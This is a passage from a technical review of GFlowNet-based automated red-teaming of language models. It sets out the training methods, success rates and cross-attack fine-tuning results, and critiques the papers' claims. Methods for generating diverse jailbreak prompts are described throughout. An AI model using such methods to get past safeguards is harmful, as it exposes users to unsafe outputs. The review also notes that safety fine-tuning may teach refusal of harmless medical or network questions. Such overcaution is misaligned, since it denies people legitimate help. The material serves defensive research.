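For the cross-attack test, Lee and colleagues had Gemma-2b-it write refusals to 1,024 prompts from each method and fine-tuned it on them. They then ran the methods' prompts against each of the resulting models. These are the success rates for three kinds of prompt:

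| Fine-tuned on prompts from | In-context learning | GFlowNet alone | GFlowNet, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.3% | 11.6% | 85.2% |
| The 3,003-prompt GPT-2 model | 18.5% | 11.9% | 92.3% |
| In-context learning | 15.2% | 10.8% | 82.5% |
| REINFORCE | 17.2% | 11.1% | 81.1% |
| GFlowNet alone | 17.7% | 11.1% | 88.1% |
| GFlowNet, two stages | 1.7% | 0.7% | 3.8% |

Only the two-stage prompts made a real difference, and they also protected the model against the other methods' prompts. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that diversity is important.

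The sets differ in the number of successful prompts as well as in diversity. The set from the GFlowNet alone contains about 120, while the two-stage set contains about 870. Gemma-2b-it already refused almost nine out of ten of the prompts from the GFlowNet alone, so training it to refuse them again teaches it little. The REINFORCE set contains around 1,000 successes, but nearly all of them are the same prompt, and training on it didn't help either. The experiment therefore supports the view that a training set needs many successful prompts that differ from one another. It doesn't show how much extra protection variety gives when the number of successes is the same. The figure of 3.8% may also be too favorable, because Lee and colleagues don't state whether they tested on the prompts they had trained on or on new ones from the same generator.

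Fine-tuning changed the model's scores on six standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning by at most about one percentage point. None of these benchmarks tests whether the model has started to refuse harmless requests, the expected side effect of training on refusals.

### Many searchers and one trainer

Trajectory balance can use prompts from any source, so the computers that write prompts don't have to wait for the one that trains the generator. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman et al., 2025) uses this property to run both processes in parallel. Several "searchers", each with a slightly outdated copy of the generator, write prompts, score them and add them to a shared store. A single trainer continuously draws from the store, sometimes preferring recent prompts and sometimes high-scoring ones, and the system periodically sends the updated generator back to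 the searchers.

For the paper's other tasks, arithmetic problems and text summaries, Bartoldson and colleagues replace the learned $Z$ with an estimate from each batch. They estimate $\log Z$ by averaging $\log R(x) - \log p_\theta(x)$ over a group of texts, because this difference would equal $\log Z$ for every text if the generator matched its target exactly.

For red teaming they extend Lee and colleagues' code and leave out the second stage. The first group of results in the table has GPT-2 as both generator and target. In the second, Llama-3.2-1B is the generator and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the target:

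| Method | GPUs | Hours | Success rate | Pairwise similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: original GFlowNet | 1 | 11.9 | 96.6% | 0.35 |
| GPT-2: asynchronous | 4 | 1.7 | 94.5% | 0.58 |
| GPT-2: asynchronous | 64 | 2.9 | 97.6% | 0.51 |
| Llama: original GFlowNet | 1 | 37.4 | 100% | 0.68 |
| Llama: asynchronous | 8 | 5.7 | 98.1% | 0.65 |
| Llama: asynchronous, larger store | 8 | 5.7 | 94.8% | 0.63 |

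The speedup is about sevenfold for both GPT-2 and Llama, but the number of processors differs. The four-processor GPT-2 run used a little over half the total processor time of the original method, while the Llama run used about a fifth more than the original. The paper lists better diversity among the system's advantages. Going from 4 to 64 processors did make the GPT-2 prompts more varied, but they were still less varied than those of the original method.

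The Llama results also suggest that the second stage is responsible for much of the variety. With the same pair of models, the original GFlowNet alone has a pairwise similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.167 for Lee and colleagues' two-stage version. The experiments may differ in other respects, such as the version of Llama-Guard, but the gap is large. Yun and colleagues later found that GFlowNet generators also struggle to cover different categories of harm.

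### English and Turkish

*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-stage method to more recent models and, for the first time, to Turkish. The generator is Qwen3-1.7b, the main target is Gemma3-4b, and the judge is Qwen3Guard-8b.

Lee and colleagues' starting dataset seemed too repetitive and too heavily weighted towards hate speech, so they removed near-duplicates, which left 2,500 prompts, and added 600 of their own that try to manipulate the target. They also translated the original and new datasets into Turkish. In both languages, generators that started from the new dataset did better.

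A prompt counts as a success if its average judge score over five answers exceeds 0.5. When the generator was trained on the dataset alone, 8% of its prompts succeeded. After both GFlowNet stages, 79% did, and pairwise similarity fell from 0.62 to 0.54. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two stages, but it shows the procedure working on a newer model than those Lee and colleagues tested.

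The Turkish prompts succeeded more often than the English ones but were less varied. When Ozcam and colleagues ran both sets on the larger Gemma3-12b, the English prompts kept their high success rate, but the Turkish ones lost much of theirs. The researchers attribute the drop to the Turkish prompts' lack of variety, which would match what happened to REINFORCE's prompts in the earlier experiments. The larger model might also be better at recognising harmful requests in Turkish.

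In Turkish, training with LlamaGuard3-8b instead of Qwen3Guard produced prompts that were more successful but less varied. In English, the effect was reversed. One possible reason is that the judges aren't equally reliable in both languages. Wichers and colleagues suspected the same of their classifier with German answers. Checking a sample of the Turkish answers by hand would show whether the higher success rate is real.

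Ozcam and colleagues concede that their prompts are rather similar to one another but argue that the high toxicity scores offset this. That may be good enough for showing that a model can fail, but it is a weak argument for a test set, because another successful prompt like those already in the set doesn't reveal a failure the set has missed.

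## Stable-GFlowNet: training without estimating the normalising constant

Kwon and colleagues presented Stable-GFlowNet at ICML 2026. They attribute the narrow output of earlier GFlowNet generators to unstable training, which they say results from the learned estimate of the normalising constant $Z$ and noisy scores from the judge. Their method replaces trajectory balance with a loss that compares prompts in pairs and doesn't contain $Z$. It also skips some pairs and rejects gibberish.

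### What a wrong estimate of Z does

For a prompt $x$, write

$$f(x) = \log p(x) - \log R(x),$$

where $p$ is the generator's distribution and $R$ the reward. Trajectory balance minimises $(\log Z_\theta + f(x))^2$. As the four-prompt example in the last section showed, a wrong $\log Z_\theta$ distorts the training steps, and the errors don't cancel for prompts from the replay buffer. If the estimate is too low, training pushes the probability of every stored prompt up too hard, so the generator drifts towards what the buffer already contains. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023) had already warned that a wrong estimate can reverse the direction of the gradient.

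*GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) shows that when the generator trains on its own samples, learning $\log Z$ amounts to keeping a running average of $-f$ over past batches, which lags behind a generator that changes quickly. The estimate also needs a reasonable starting value. In a side experiment, Kwon and colleagues used GFlowNets to assemble molecules from ten kinds of fragment, and trajectory balance converged when the estimate started at 10 but not when it started at 0. There are about $10^{10}$ possible molecules with rewards between 0.001 and $e$, so the true $\log Z$ lies between 16 and 24.

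*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble in training language models on mathematics. It examines an earlier method that uses a small neural network to predict $\log Z$ for each question. Its gradients exceeded one million in 55 of 421 training steps, and replacing the network's output with random numbers changed accuracy only from 35.6% to 36.2%. The method also failed to converge on a red-teaming task with noisy rewards. Lee and colleagues' generator needs a single value of $\log Z$ instead of one per question, so the problem should be milder there.

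Noise from the judge enters $f$ through $\log R$. Kwon and colleagues' reward already reduces this noise, because $R(x)$ is the judge's average score. If four answers score 0.99 and one scores 0.01, $\log R$ is about 0.2 lower than if all five had scored 0.99. Under Lee and colleagues' reward, the same low score lowers $\log R$ by about 9.

### Comparing prompts in pairs

The contrastive loss for two prompts is

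$$L(x_1,x_2) = \left(f(x_1) - f(x_2)\right)^2.$$

Suppose $f$ is 3 for the first prompt and 5 for the second, so the loss is $(3-5)^2 = 4$. Adding the same constant to both values doesn't change the loss, so $\log Z$, which is the same for every prompt, has no effect. Training lowers the loss by raising the first prompt's probability relative to the second's.

For independent draws from the generator, the expected loss is

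$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x_1)-f(x_2))^2\right] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[f^2] - 2\,(\mathbb{E}[f])^2 = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

If $T = 0.1$ and a generator writes each of the four prompts from the first section with probability 0.25, the values of $f$ are −10.4 for A, −9.4 for B and C, and −2.4 for D. Their variance is 10.25, so the expected loss is 20.5. About 99% of that loss comes from pairs that include D, the harmless prompt that the generator writes far too often.

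Comparing all pairs in a batch of $N$ prompts takes about $N^2$ subtractions but no extra runs of the generator. In Kwon and colleagues' measurements, computing the loss took less than a millisecond of a 4.4-second training step.

The pairwise form is less distinctive than it looks. In any batch,

$$\sum_{i<j}(f_i-f_j)^2 = N\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2,$$

where $\bar f$ is the batch average. Comparing all pairs is therefore the same as trajectory balance with $-\bar f$ in place of $\log Z_\theta$, which is the batch estimate that Bartoldson and colleagues used for arithmetic and summaries. *Embarrassingly Parallel GFlowNets* (2024) introduced a pairwise loss for combining separately trained GFlowNets, and Kwon and colleagues acknowledge the precedent.

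The batch average is a poor estimate of $Z$ until training is nearly finished. Even with unlimited samples,

$$-\mathbb{E}[f] = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(p \parallel p^*),$$

so it falls short by exactly the reverse KL divergence. For the four prompts it gives 7.9 instead of 9.55. The benefit comes from centring the errors. The pushes on the prompts in a batch now add up to zero, so training can't push all of them up at once. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) gives the same explanation for the lower variance of such losses.

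Removing the learned $Z$ isn't always enough. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a loss based on this variance barely improved on the starting model. Their own method uses the batch average but also limits very large errors and corrects for samples from outdated versions of the model.

### The proof and its full-support assumption

Kwon and colleagues prove that the new loss has the same optimum as trajectory balance. If the expected loss is zero, the variance of $f$ is zero, so $f$ has the same value $C$ for every prompt the generator can write, and $p(x) = e^C R(x)$. If the generator can write every prompt, summing both sides over all prompts gives $1 = e^C Z$, so $p(x) = R(x)/Z$.

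The proof assumes *full support*, meaning that the generator gives every prompt a nonzero probability. Language models satisfy this in theory, but most of the training prompts come from the generator, so a prompt it almost never produces hardly affects the loss.

Suppose a generator produces A, B and D in the right proportions but produces C only once in a million prompts, when C should make up 21% of its output. At $T = 0.1$, the value of $f$ for C differs from the others by 12.5, a large error, yet the expected loss is only 0.0003. With 64 new prompts per step, a 400-step run produces 25,600 prompts, and there is a 97% chance that none of them is C.

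Whitammer and colleagues describe choosing training prompts as choosing how much each prompt's error counts. On the generator's own samples, the contrastive loss has the same average gradient as trajectory balance, up to a constant, so it also penalises missing modes only weakly.

The replay buffer helps to some extent. It holds 1,000 prompts and supplies a third of each batch. Prompts are added only if they score above about 0.08 and have a cosine similarity below 0.4. But the buffer can't supply a kind of prompt that the generator has never produced.

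### Skipping pairs with similar rewards

A difference between two noisy rewards contains the noise of both. Kwon and colleagues therefore ignore any pair whose log rewards differ by no more than a threshold σ. They set σ to 0.5, so they use a pair only if one reward is more than 1.65 times the other. For example, they never directly compare a prompt with a reward of 0.9 to one with a reward of 0.6, but they compare both to a prompt with a reward of 0.1.

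With exact rewards, this leaves the target distribution unchanged as long as a chain of counted pairs connects every prompt to every other. In the four-prompt world, training ignores all pairs among A, B and C but still counts the pair each of them forms with D, so zero loss requires all four to have the same $f$. Without D, no counted pairs would remain, and any mixture of A, B and C would have zero loss.

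Kwon and colleagues argue from random graph theory that such chains probably exist. With exact rewards, they must exist if the highest and lowest log rewards differ by more than 2σ. Every prompt's log reward is then more than σ away from that of the highest- or lowest-scoring prompt, and those two prompts also form a counted pair. At σ = 0.5, one prompt scoring 0.9 and another scoring below 0.33 are enough.

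The paper's test on a 16-by-16 grid with four peaks fits this rule. The log rewards span about 5.7, so the pairs should stay connected up to a σ of about 2.8. Kwon and colleagues found that the pairs were connected at a σ of 2, connected about 60% of the time at 3, and never connected at higher values, where training failed. In the same test, trajectory balance explored one of the four peaks poorly, while the contrastive loss captured it fairly well.

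Skipping pairs can introduce a small distortion when rewards are noisy. Suppose two prompts' true log rewards differ by 0.4 and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.3. Training uses the pair only when the measured difference happens to be large, so the differences it uses average about 0.7 rather than 0.4. Comparisons with other prompts limit this distortion, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

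### Gibberish and the fluency threshold

According to Kwon and colleagues, judges give gibberish roughly random scores, often between 0.2 and 0.3. When they trained on the judge's score alone, the generators using trajectory balance and the contrastive loss both learned to write gibberish, so neither found a successful attack.

The target distribution itself causes this, although Kwon and colleagues describe it as getting stuck in a local optimum. A successful prompt that scores 0.95 has only about four times the weight of a gibberish string that scores 0.25. Because there are vastly more gibberish strings than sentences, even a generator that matched the target distribution exactly would produce almost only gibberish.

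Lee and colleagues prevent this by multiplying the reward by the prior. Kwon and colleagues object that this ties the generator too closely to the reference model, and they use a threshold instead. They average the log-probabilities of the seven tokens in each prompt that are least likely under the reference model, and reject the prompt if the average is below a cutoff. A cutoff of around −10 gave the best balance between success and variety. At −20 or lower, training again found nothing.

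Averaging over seven tokens allows a name or another rare word, while a stricter version that uses only the least likely token blocks them. A threshold on the prompt's total log-probability would penalise longer prompts.

In the published algorithm, a rejected prompt gets a log reward of −300. When it is paired with a normal prompt that the generator is equally likely to produce, the pair adds about 90,000 to the loss, so training strongly discourages gibberish.

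With the threshold, the target weights every passing prompt by its judge score alone, however unusual its wording. The three prompts in Lee and colleagues' example, which the prior separated by a factor of up to $e^{62}$, would be almost equally probable if they all passed. Longer prompts also become more likely, because fluent long texts far outnumber fluent short ones and no prior offsets this. Kwon and colleagues observed longer prompts with this threshold than with one on total log-probability.

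The published reward also favours failures only weakly, since a score of 0.9 carries nine times the weight of a score of 0.1. Only 0.23% of the starting model's prompts caused failures. If failures were equally rare among all fluent prompts, harmless prompts would have to score below about 0.0002 on average for failures to make up 92% of the target distribution. If they score higher, a generator with a 92% success rate has concentrated on failures instead of matching its target.

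### Attack results

The generator is Qwen2.5-1.5B, first fine-tuned on two collections of safety-related prompts. The target is the instruction-tuned version of the same model, and Llama-Guard-3-8B is the judge. Each method generated 1,024 prompts in each of three trials. A prompt succeeds if its average score over five answers exceeds 0.5, and *unique attacks* are the distinct clusters among the successful prompts.

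| Method | Unique attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2 | 0.23% |
| In-context learning | 21 | 2.54% |
| PPO | 3 | 91.70% |
| PPO with novelty | 4 | 36.75% |
| GFlowNet, trajectory balance | 17.67 | 93.75% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75.33 | 7.36% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 66.11% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 92.55% |

Stable-GFlowNet succeeds about as often as the earlier GFlowNet and PPO, but its successful prompts form far more clusters. In a summary for general readers, Kwon and colleagues say that it finds roughly seven times as many types of attack as the previous best method. That ratio is correct for the earlier GFlowNet, but Jailbreak-R1, an 8-billion-parameter attack model that they did not retrain for this target, found more than half as many clusters as Stable-GFlowNet with only about 75 successful prompts.

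The baselines have other weaknesses. Kwon and colleagues describe the earlier GFlowNet as trajectory balance with a replay buffer and don't mention Lee and colleagues' second stage, which greatly increased variety in the original work. The table also leaves out Active Attacks, although Kwon and colleagues borrow parts of their setup from it. The success rate is doubtful for Rainbow Teaming, which searches over fixed styles and topics, because another table in the paper lists only 38 successes among the method's 1,024 prompts (3.7%).

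All six examples the paper prints for Stable-GFlowNet share one sentence pattern and differ mainly in subject, so a high count of unique attacks can include many variations on a single approach. Stable-GFlowNet's successful attacks do, however, fall into seven of the judge's harm categories, compared with four for the earlier GFlowNet.

### Where the gain comes from

Kwon and colleagues also trained with each loss on several versions of the reward and counted unique attacks:

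| Reward | Trajectory balance | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Judge score times prior | 14 | 20 |
| Threshold on total log-probability | 65 | 78 |
| Threshold on least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Replacing the prior with the fluency threshold raises the count from 14 to 67 with the old loss. No longer estimating $Z$ raises it to 108, and skipping similar pairs raises it to 121. By this measure, changing the target distribution accounts for more of the gain over the earlier GFlowNet than removing the estimate of $Z$ does.

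The smaller steps are hard to separate from chance. Kwon and colleagues also tested the batch average in place of $Z$, which gave 106 unique attacks and a success rate of 91.4%. The contrastive loss gave 108 and 82.9%. The two losses are identical apart from a constant factor, so the 8.5-point gap must come from random variation or different effective step sizes. Skipping similar pairs raised the success rate by 9.3 points, hardly more than that gap, and added 13 unique attacks, which matches the full method's standard deviation between trials. Kwon and colleagues concede that the contrastive loss alone has no consistent advantage over batch averages, and they value it because it makes skipping pairs possible.

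### Cross-attack tests

Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned the target to refuse each method's prompts, then attacked the resulting models. The table shows success rates for the two GFlowNet methods:

| Target fine-tuned on prompts from | Earlier GFlowNet | Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 93.75% | 92.55% |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 4.69% | 22.53% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 19.86% | 56.25% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 64.13% | 83.24% |
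| Stable-GFlowNet | 0.03% | 0.75% |

A target model trained on the earlier GFlowNet's prompts still fails on 22.53% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts. When the target is trained on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts instead, it fails on 0.03% of the earlier GFlowNet's prompts, which is a lower rate than after training on the earlier GFlowNet's own prompts.

This comparison also addresses whether the extra protection comes from having more successful prompts, which Lee and colleagues' experiment left open. The two GFlowNets produce about the same number, so quantity can't explain the difference, and variety is the most likely reason. Copying prompts from low-success methods brought their training sets to a similar size, around 900, but copies add no new information.

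Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original model's 60.4%. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't refuse everything, but MMLU doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests, and neither do the benchmarks Lee and colleagues used.

### Other targets and another judge

The same prompts also work on models the generator never trained against, though the results are less clear-cut than Kwon and colleagues suggest when they call the performance "overwhelming". The published table gives success rates as percentages for two models and apparently as fractions for the other two. It lists 0.51% for gpt-oss-20B, for instance, which would be five successful prompts, alongside 90 unique attacks. Reading those entries as fractions gives:

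| Target | Earlier GFlowNet: success | Earlier GFlowNet: unique attacks | Stable-GFlowNet: success | Stable-GFlowNet: unique attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 11.3% | 3 | 15.0% | 35 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 32.2% | 6 | 15.0% | 52 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3% | 3 | 18% | 37 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 31% | 6 | 51% | 90 |

On Llama3.2-3B, the earlier GFlowNet's average success rate is twice that of Stable-GFlowNet. The standard deviations are about as large as the averages (32 points for the earlier method and 17 for Stable-GFlowNet), so three trials are too few to rank the two methods. Stable-GFlowNet finds clearly more unique attacks than the earlier GFlowNet, but its lead over simpler methods is less clear. In-context learning found 78 unique attacks on gpt-oss-20B, and Rainbow Teaming found 31 on Gemma3-4B.

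Kwon and colleagues scored the attacks with a second classifier, ShieldGemma-9B, to check whether the generator had merely learned Llama-Guard's quirks. Stable-GFlowNet's success rate was 93.6%, slightly higher than with Llama-Guard, but its unique attacks fell from 134 to 107. The earlier GFlowNet also kept a high success rate, at 91.4%. Most of the successes therefore don't depend on one judge's weaknesses, but the two classifiers could share some mistakes, and the paper reports no human check of the answers. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't correct the judge's biases and that they tested only single-prompt attacks.

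## Active Attacks: changing the target to force exploration

Kwon and colleagues changed the loss and the reward but not the target system. Active Attacks, a method from Yun and colleagues, changes the target instead. It keeps the reward function and the trajectory balance loss with its learned $Z$, but repairs the target several times during training so that prompts the generator has already found stop earning a reward.

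Active Attacks aims to fix a kind of collapse that embeddings can miss. Its judge, Llama Guard 2, sorts unsafe answers into 11 categories of harm. The paper's six sample prompts from an ordinary GFlowNet generator all fall into the privacy category and seek much the same personal information. The samples from REINFORCE and PPO with novelty all fall under non-violent crime. Six prompts per method isn't much evidence, but the GFlowNet's prompts looked fairly varied by cosine distance, so that measure alone would not have revealed the problem.

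### An optimum that training doesn't reach

In theory this shouldn't happen. A GFlowNet with zero loss writes every kind of failing prompt in proportion to its reward. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Boosted GFlowNets*, explain the gap between theory and practice by splitting the average loss into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = q_{\text{easy}}\,L_{\text{easy}} + q_{\text{hard}}\,L_{\text{hard}}.$$

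Here $q_{\text{easy}}$ and $q_{\text{hard}}$ are the shares of training examples from easy-to-reach and hard-to-reach regions, and the two $L$ terms are the average losses there. Training fits the easy region first, so $L_{\text{easy}}$ goes to zero. The remaining signal is $q_{\text{hard}}L_{\text{hard}}$, which is tiny if the generator almost never visits the hard region, even if the loss there is large.

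*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) gives a simple example. The generator walks along a chain of 100 states and can stop at any of them. The first and last states have a reward of 101, and the others have a reward of 1. An optimal generator would stop at each end about a third of the time. But a generator that initially continues with probability one half at every state reaches the far end about once in $10^{30}$ walks, so it never finds the high reward there. A red-teaming generator faces a similar problem when a failure appears only after several unlikely word choices in a row.

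Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers*, measured the gap on an artificial problem with a known answer. The objects are points on a four-dimensional grid with 32 positions per side, and the generator builds each one by moving outward from a corner. The grid has 1,296 high-reward points, or modes, in 16 separate clusters with almost no reward around them. These modes hold about 95% of the target distribution's probability. After 384,000 reward evaluations, a GFlowNet trained on its own samples had found an average of 16.6 modes.

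### The procedure

Active Attacks wraps a loop around ordinary GFlowNet training:

1. Train the generator for 1,000 steps against the current target, and save every prompt whose judge score passes a threshold.
2. Instruct the target to refuse each prompt saved so far, and fine-tune it on the resulting pairs of prompts and refusals.
3. Reset the generator to its starting point, a language model fine-tuned on known harmful prompts, and empty its replay buffer.
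4. Return to the first step.

A full run of 5,000 steps has five rounds of search with four repairs in between. Yun and colleagues then pool the saved prompts from all rounds and train a last generator to imitate them, much like Lee and colleagues' second stage. They draw 1,024 prompts from it for the final safety fine-tuning, so the final model learns from all the rounds at once. This avoids the bias that separate, sequential repairs could introduce.

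The method includes the reset because a generator that has specialised in one kind of prompt may keep producing it. Emptying the buffer also removes scores that were computed for the old target and no longer apply.

### What fine-tuning does to the energy

The energy depends on the target's answers, so it changes when the target does, and round $k$ has its own distribution:

$$p^*_k(x) \propto p_0(x)\,\exp(-E_k(x)/T).$$

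Yun and colleagues use $T = 0.1$ throughout. Fine-tuning the target raises the energy of the prompts already found, and of similar prompts if the target generalises.

Suppose that in the world of four prompts the first generator finds A and B but misses C, so it writes A 73% of the time and B 27%. The repair lowers the judge scores of A and B to 0.1, the same as the harmless D. In the second round C has 99.7% of the probability, and a generator that matches this distribution writes C almost every time. A pool with equal numbers of prompts from both rounds is 37% A, 13% B and 50% C. Under the original target's distribution, the shares would be 58%, 21% and 21%.

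So the pool follows neither the first distribution nor the second. C appears nearly four times as often as B only because the generator found it later, even though both were equally bad failures of the original target. In the real procedure, the proportions also depend on how many prompts pass the threshold in each round.

Raising the energy of A and B removes the reward that kept pulling the generator back to the easy prompts, but it doesn't make C any easier to reach. The fresh generator still has to find C, or something near it, by chance. Similarly, removing the reward at the start of the 100-state chain would leave the chain just as long.

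Dall'Antonia and colleagues also train generators one after another, but they leave the target distribution unchanged. Each new generator trains on the residual, which is the original reward minus the part earlier generators already account for. They then sample from each generator in proportion to the reward it covers. In the four-prompt world, the first generator would supply 79% of the pool and the second 21%, restoring the original split of 58%, 21% and 21%. Their proof assumes perfect training, and the sampling weights come from learned values of $Z$, which Kwon and colleagues found unreliable with noisy judges. Dall'Antonia and colleagues tested the method on synthetic problems and peptides, not on prompts.

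### Results on four open models

The generator was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the targets were four open chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Every reinforcement-learning method got the same number of judge queries, and every experiment ran with three random seeds. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned each target on each method's prompts and then attacked it with all the methods' prompts. These are the success rates, averaged over the four targets:

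| Target fine-tuned on prompts from | REINFORCE | PPO with novelty | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 92.2% | 81.5% | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| REINFORCE | 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| PPO with novelty | 13.4% | 0.0% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| GFlowNet | 6.6% | 16.4% | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Active Attacks | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The paper's main measure is the defence rate, the share of prompts that fail. It averaged 99.71% after fine-tuning the target on Active Attacks' prompts and 91.00% after fine-tuning on the GFlowNet's. Those averages include two weak sets of prompts, from in-context learning and from a generator with no reinforcement learning, which fail about 98% of the time even before the target is fine-tuned. Without them the averages are 99.7% and 86.7%, so including them understates the difference.

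Repairing the smallest target added 78 minutes, or about 6%, to a 22.5-hour GFlowNet run. Fine-tuning a larger target would take longer.

The paper also claims a gain of more than 400 times, which its abstract describes as an improvement in cross-attack success from 0.07% to 31.28%. This gain is the ratio of two success rates measured with different prompts on different models, not an increase in a single rate. Active Attacks' prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time on a target fine-tuned on the GFlowNet's prompts, while the GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time on a target fine-tuned on Active Attacks' prompts. On the original targets, Active Attacks' prompts succeed somewhat less often than the GFlowNet's.

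The ratio of 31.28% to 0.07% is unstable because its denominator is so small. If each test set held 1,024 prompts, 0.07% is about two successful prompts across three runs, and one more success would have lowered the gain to roughly 300. Both figures are also for the Qwen target alone, where the 31.28% has a standard deviation of 25.5 points. The same calculation gives about 40 for Gemma and 120 for Mistral, and is undefined for Llama because the denominator is zero. The table's figures are a sounder summary. They show that 28.1% of Active Attacks' prompts get past a defence built from the GFlowNet's prompts, while only 0.2% of the GFlowNet's prompts get past a defence built from those of Active Attacks.

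The prompts are also useful for models other than the one they were found against. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned nine other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on prompts they had found against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The fine-tuned models had defence rates between 97.5% and 99.4%. Fine-tuning on the GFlowNet's prompts instead gave rates from 56% to 91%, except for one Llama model that scored over 99% with either set. The paper's table of these results doesn't include defence rates before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from it how much either set of prompts improved the models.

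All of these tests use fixed sets of prompts, and no one trained a new generator against the final model. The procedure gives some reason to expect that a new generator would find successful attacks, because each round searched a newly repaired target and the paper reports that the variety of the prompts kept growing over the rounds. DREAM's generator also regained some of its success after a little more training against a repaired image model.

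### Categories, rounds and refusals

To measure collapse by category, Yun and colleagues define a *categorical distance*. The judge assigns every prompt to one of its 11 harm categories or to a "non-toxic" category, and the distance is the chance that two prompts from the set fall into different ones. Active Attacks scores higher than the other methods against all four targets, though the paper shows the results only as plots. The Active Attacks prompts printed as examples for the Qwen target cover six of the 11 categories.

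The measure is flawed because it counts failed prompts as a category. A generator that wrote only privacy prompts, half of which failed, would score 0.5, the same as one whose prompts all succeeded and were split evenly between privacy and hate. Readers therefore need the success rate as well as the distance, and the paper's plots show both.

The variety of the prompts increased with each of the first five rounds, then levelled off. Yun and colleagues conclude that a few repairs are enough to cover the distribution. The plateau could equally mean that the generator had run out of failures it could reach from its starting point.

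Using Llama-3.2-3B as the generator raised the success rate against the Qwen target from 87.4% to 96.8%, but lowered the average cosine distance from 0.78 to 0.65. With a different judge, HarmAug-Guard, Active Attacks still beat the GFlowNet on success (87.4% against 82.0%) and cosine distance (0.53 against 0.47). The same success rate, 87.35 ± 0.15, appears in both experiments. This may be a copying error, especially since the main results imply 77.4% for the standard setup. Adding the repair loop also improved REINFORCE and PPO.

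Fine-tuning hardly reduced the Qwen model's general ability. It scored between 0.6 points lower and 3.2 points higher than the original on six standard benchmarks. As in the earlier GFlowNet studies, none of these benchmarks measures refusals of harmless requests. The omission is more worrying here because the paper's examples of successful attacks include an ordinary medical question and a question about keeping other people off one's own network, both of which the judge labelled as specialised advice. Learning to refuse such questions makes a model less useful without making it safer. The paper doesn't mention the obvious precaution of mixing harmless requests and normal answers into the fine-tuning data.

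### Repairing the target isn't always enough

Yun and colleagues report no run that repairs the target without resetting the generator, so the contribution of the reset is unknown. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Tava used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen generator, rewarded it only for success, and never reset it. The target, Phi-4-mini, stayed fixed in one run and received a round of safety fine-tuning after every second generator update in another.

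Variety here is the average embedding distance between prompts written for the same harmful goal, as a percentage of the untrained generator's. After 12 updates, the generator had kept 50% of its variety against the fixed target and 89% against the changing one. After 24 updates, it had kept 52% and 55%, so changing the target delayed the loss of variety but did not prevent it. These are single runs, but three runs with a changing target in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) also ended with 61% to 63% of the original variety. That study aimed to reproduce a loss of diversity reported for AdvGRPO, the method from *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which can train the generator and target together.

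Active Attacks depends on the repair stopping old prompts from earning reward. In Tava's experiment, the repair didn't do this. Just after a repair, prompts that resembled earlier successes were 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than other prompts, compared with 13 points at other times. Each repair took only about 12 optimisation steps, compared with 200 larger ones in Active Attacks, so it may have been too light. The two methods also differ in training loss, the reset and the kind of variety studied (Tava looked at prompts for one goal, Yun and colleagues at categories of harm).

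### A teacher that leaves the target alone

Kim and colleagues, several of whom later worked on Active Attacks, push the generator towards missed modes without touching the target. They train a second GFlowNet, the *teacher*, to produce objects on which the main generator's error is large. In the notation for prompts, that error is

$$\delta(x) = \log R(x) - \log Z_\theta - \log p_\theta(x),$$

and the teacher's reward is

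$$\log R_{\text{teacher}}(x) = \log\left(\epsilon + c(x)\,\delta(x)^2\right) + \alpha\log R(x).$$

The factor $c(x)$ is 20 when the generator produces $x$ too rarely and 1 otherwise, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $\alpha$ sets how much the teacher also favours high rewards. The main generator trains on a mix of its own samples, the teacher's samples and, in most experiments, samples from a replay buffer.

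For the generator from the last section that writes C only once in a million prompts, $\delta$ is about 12.5 for C and close to zero for the rest. A teacher that matched its own reward would write C almost every time, and the generator would soon correct its error. The generator's target distribution stays the original $p^*$, because the teacher changes only which prompts the generator trains on.

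On the four-dimensional grid, the teacher raised the number of modes found from 16.6 to 246.6, which still leaves four fifths of the modes undiscovered. On an easier two-dimensional grid, the number rose from 734 to 2,453 out of 2,601. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that in very large spaces the teacher may itself collapse onto a few of the missing modes. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) points to the overhead of training and maintaining extra models, which applies to both the teacher and boosted GFlowNets.

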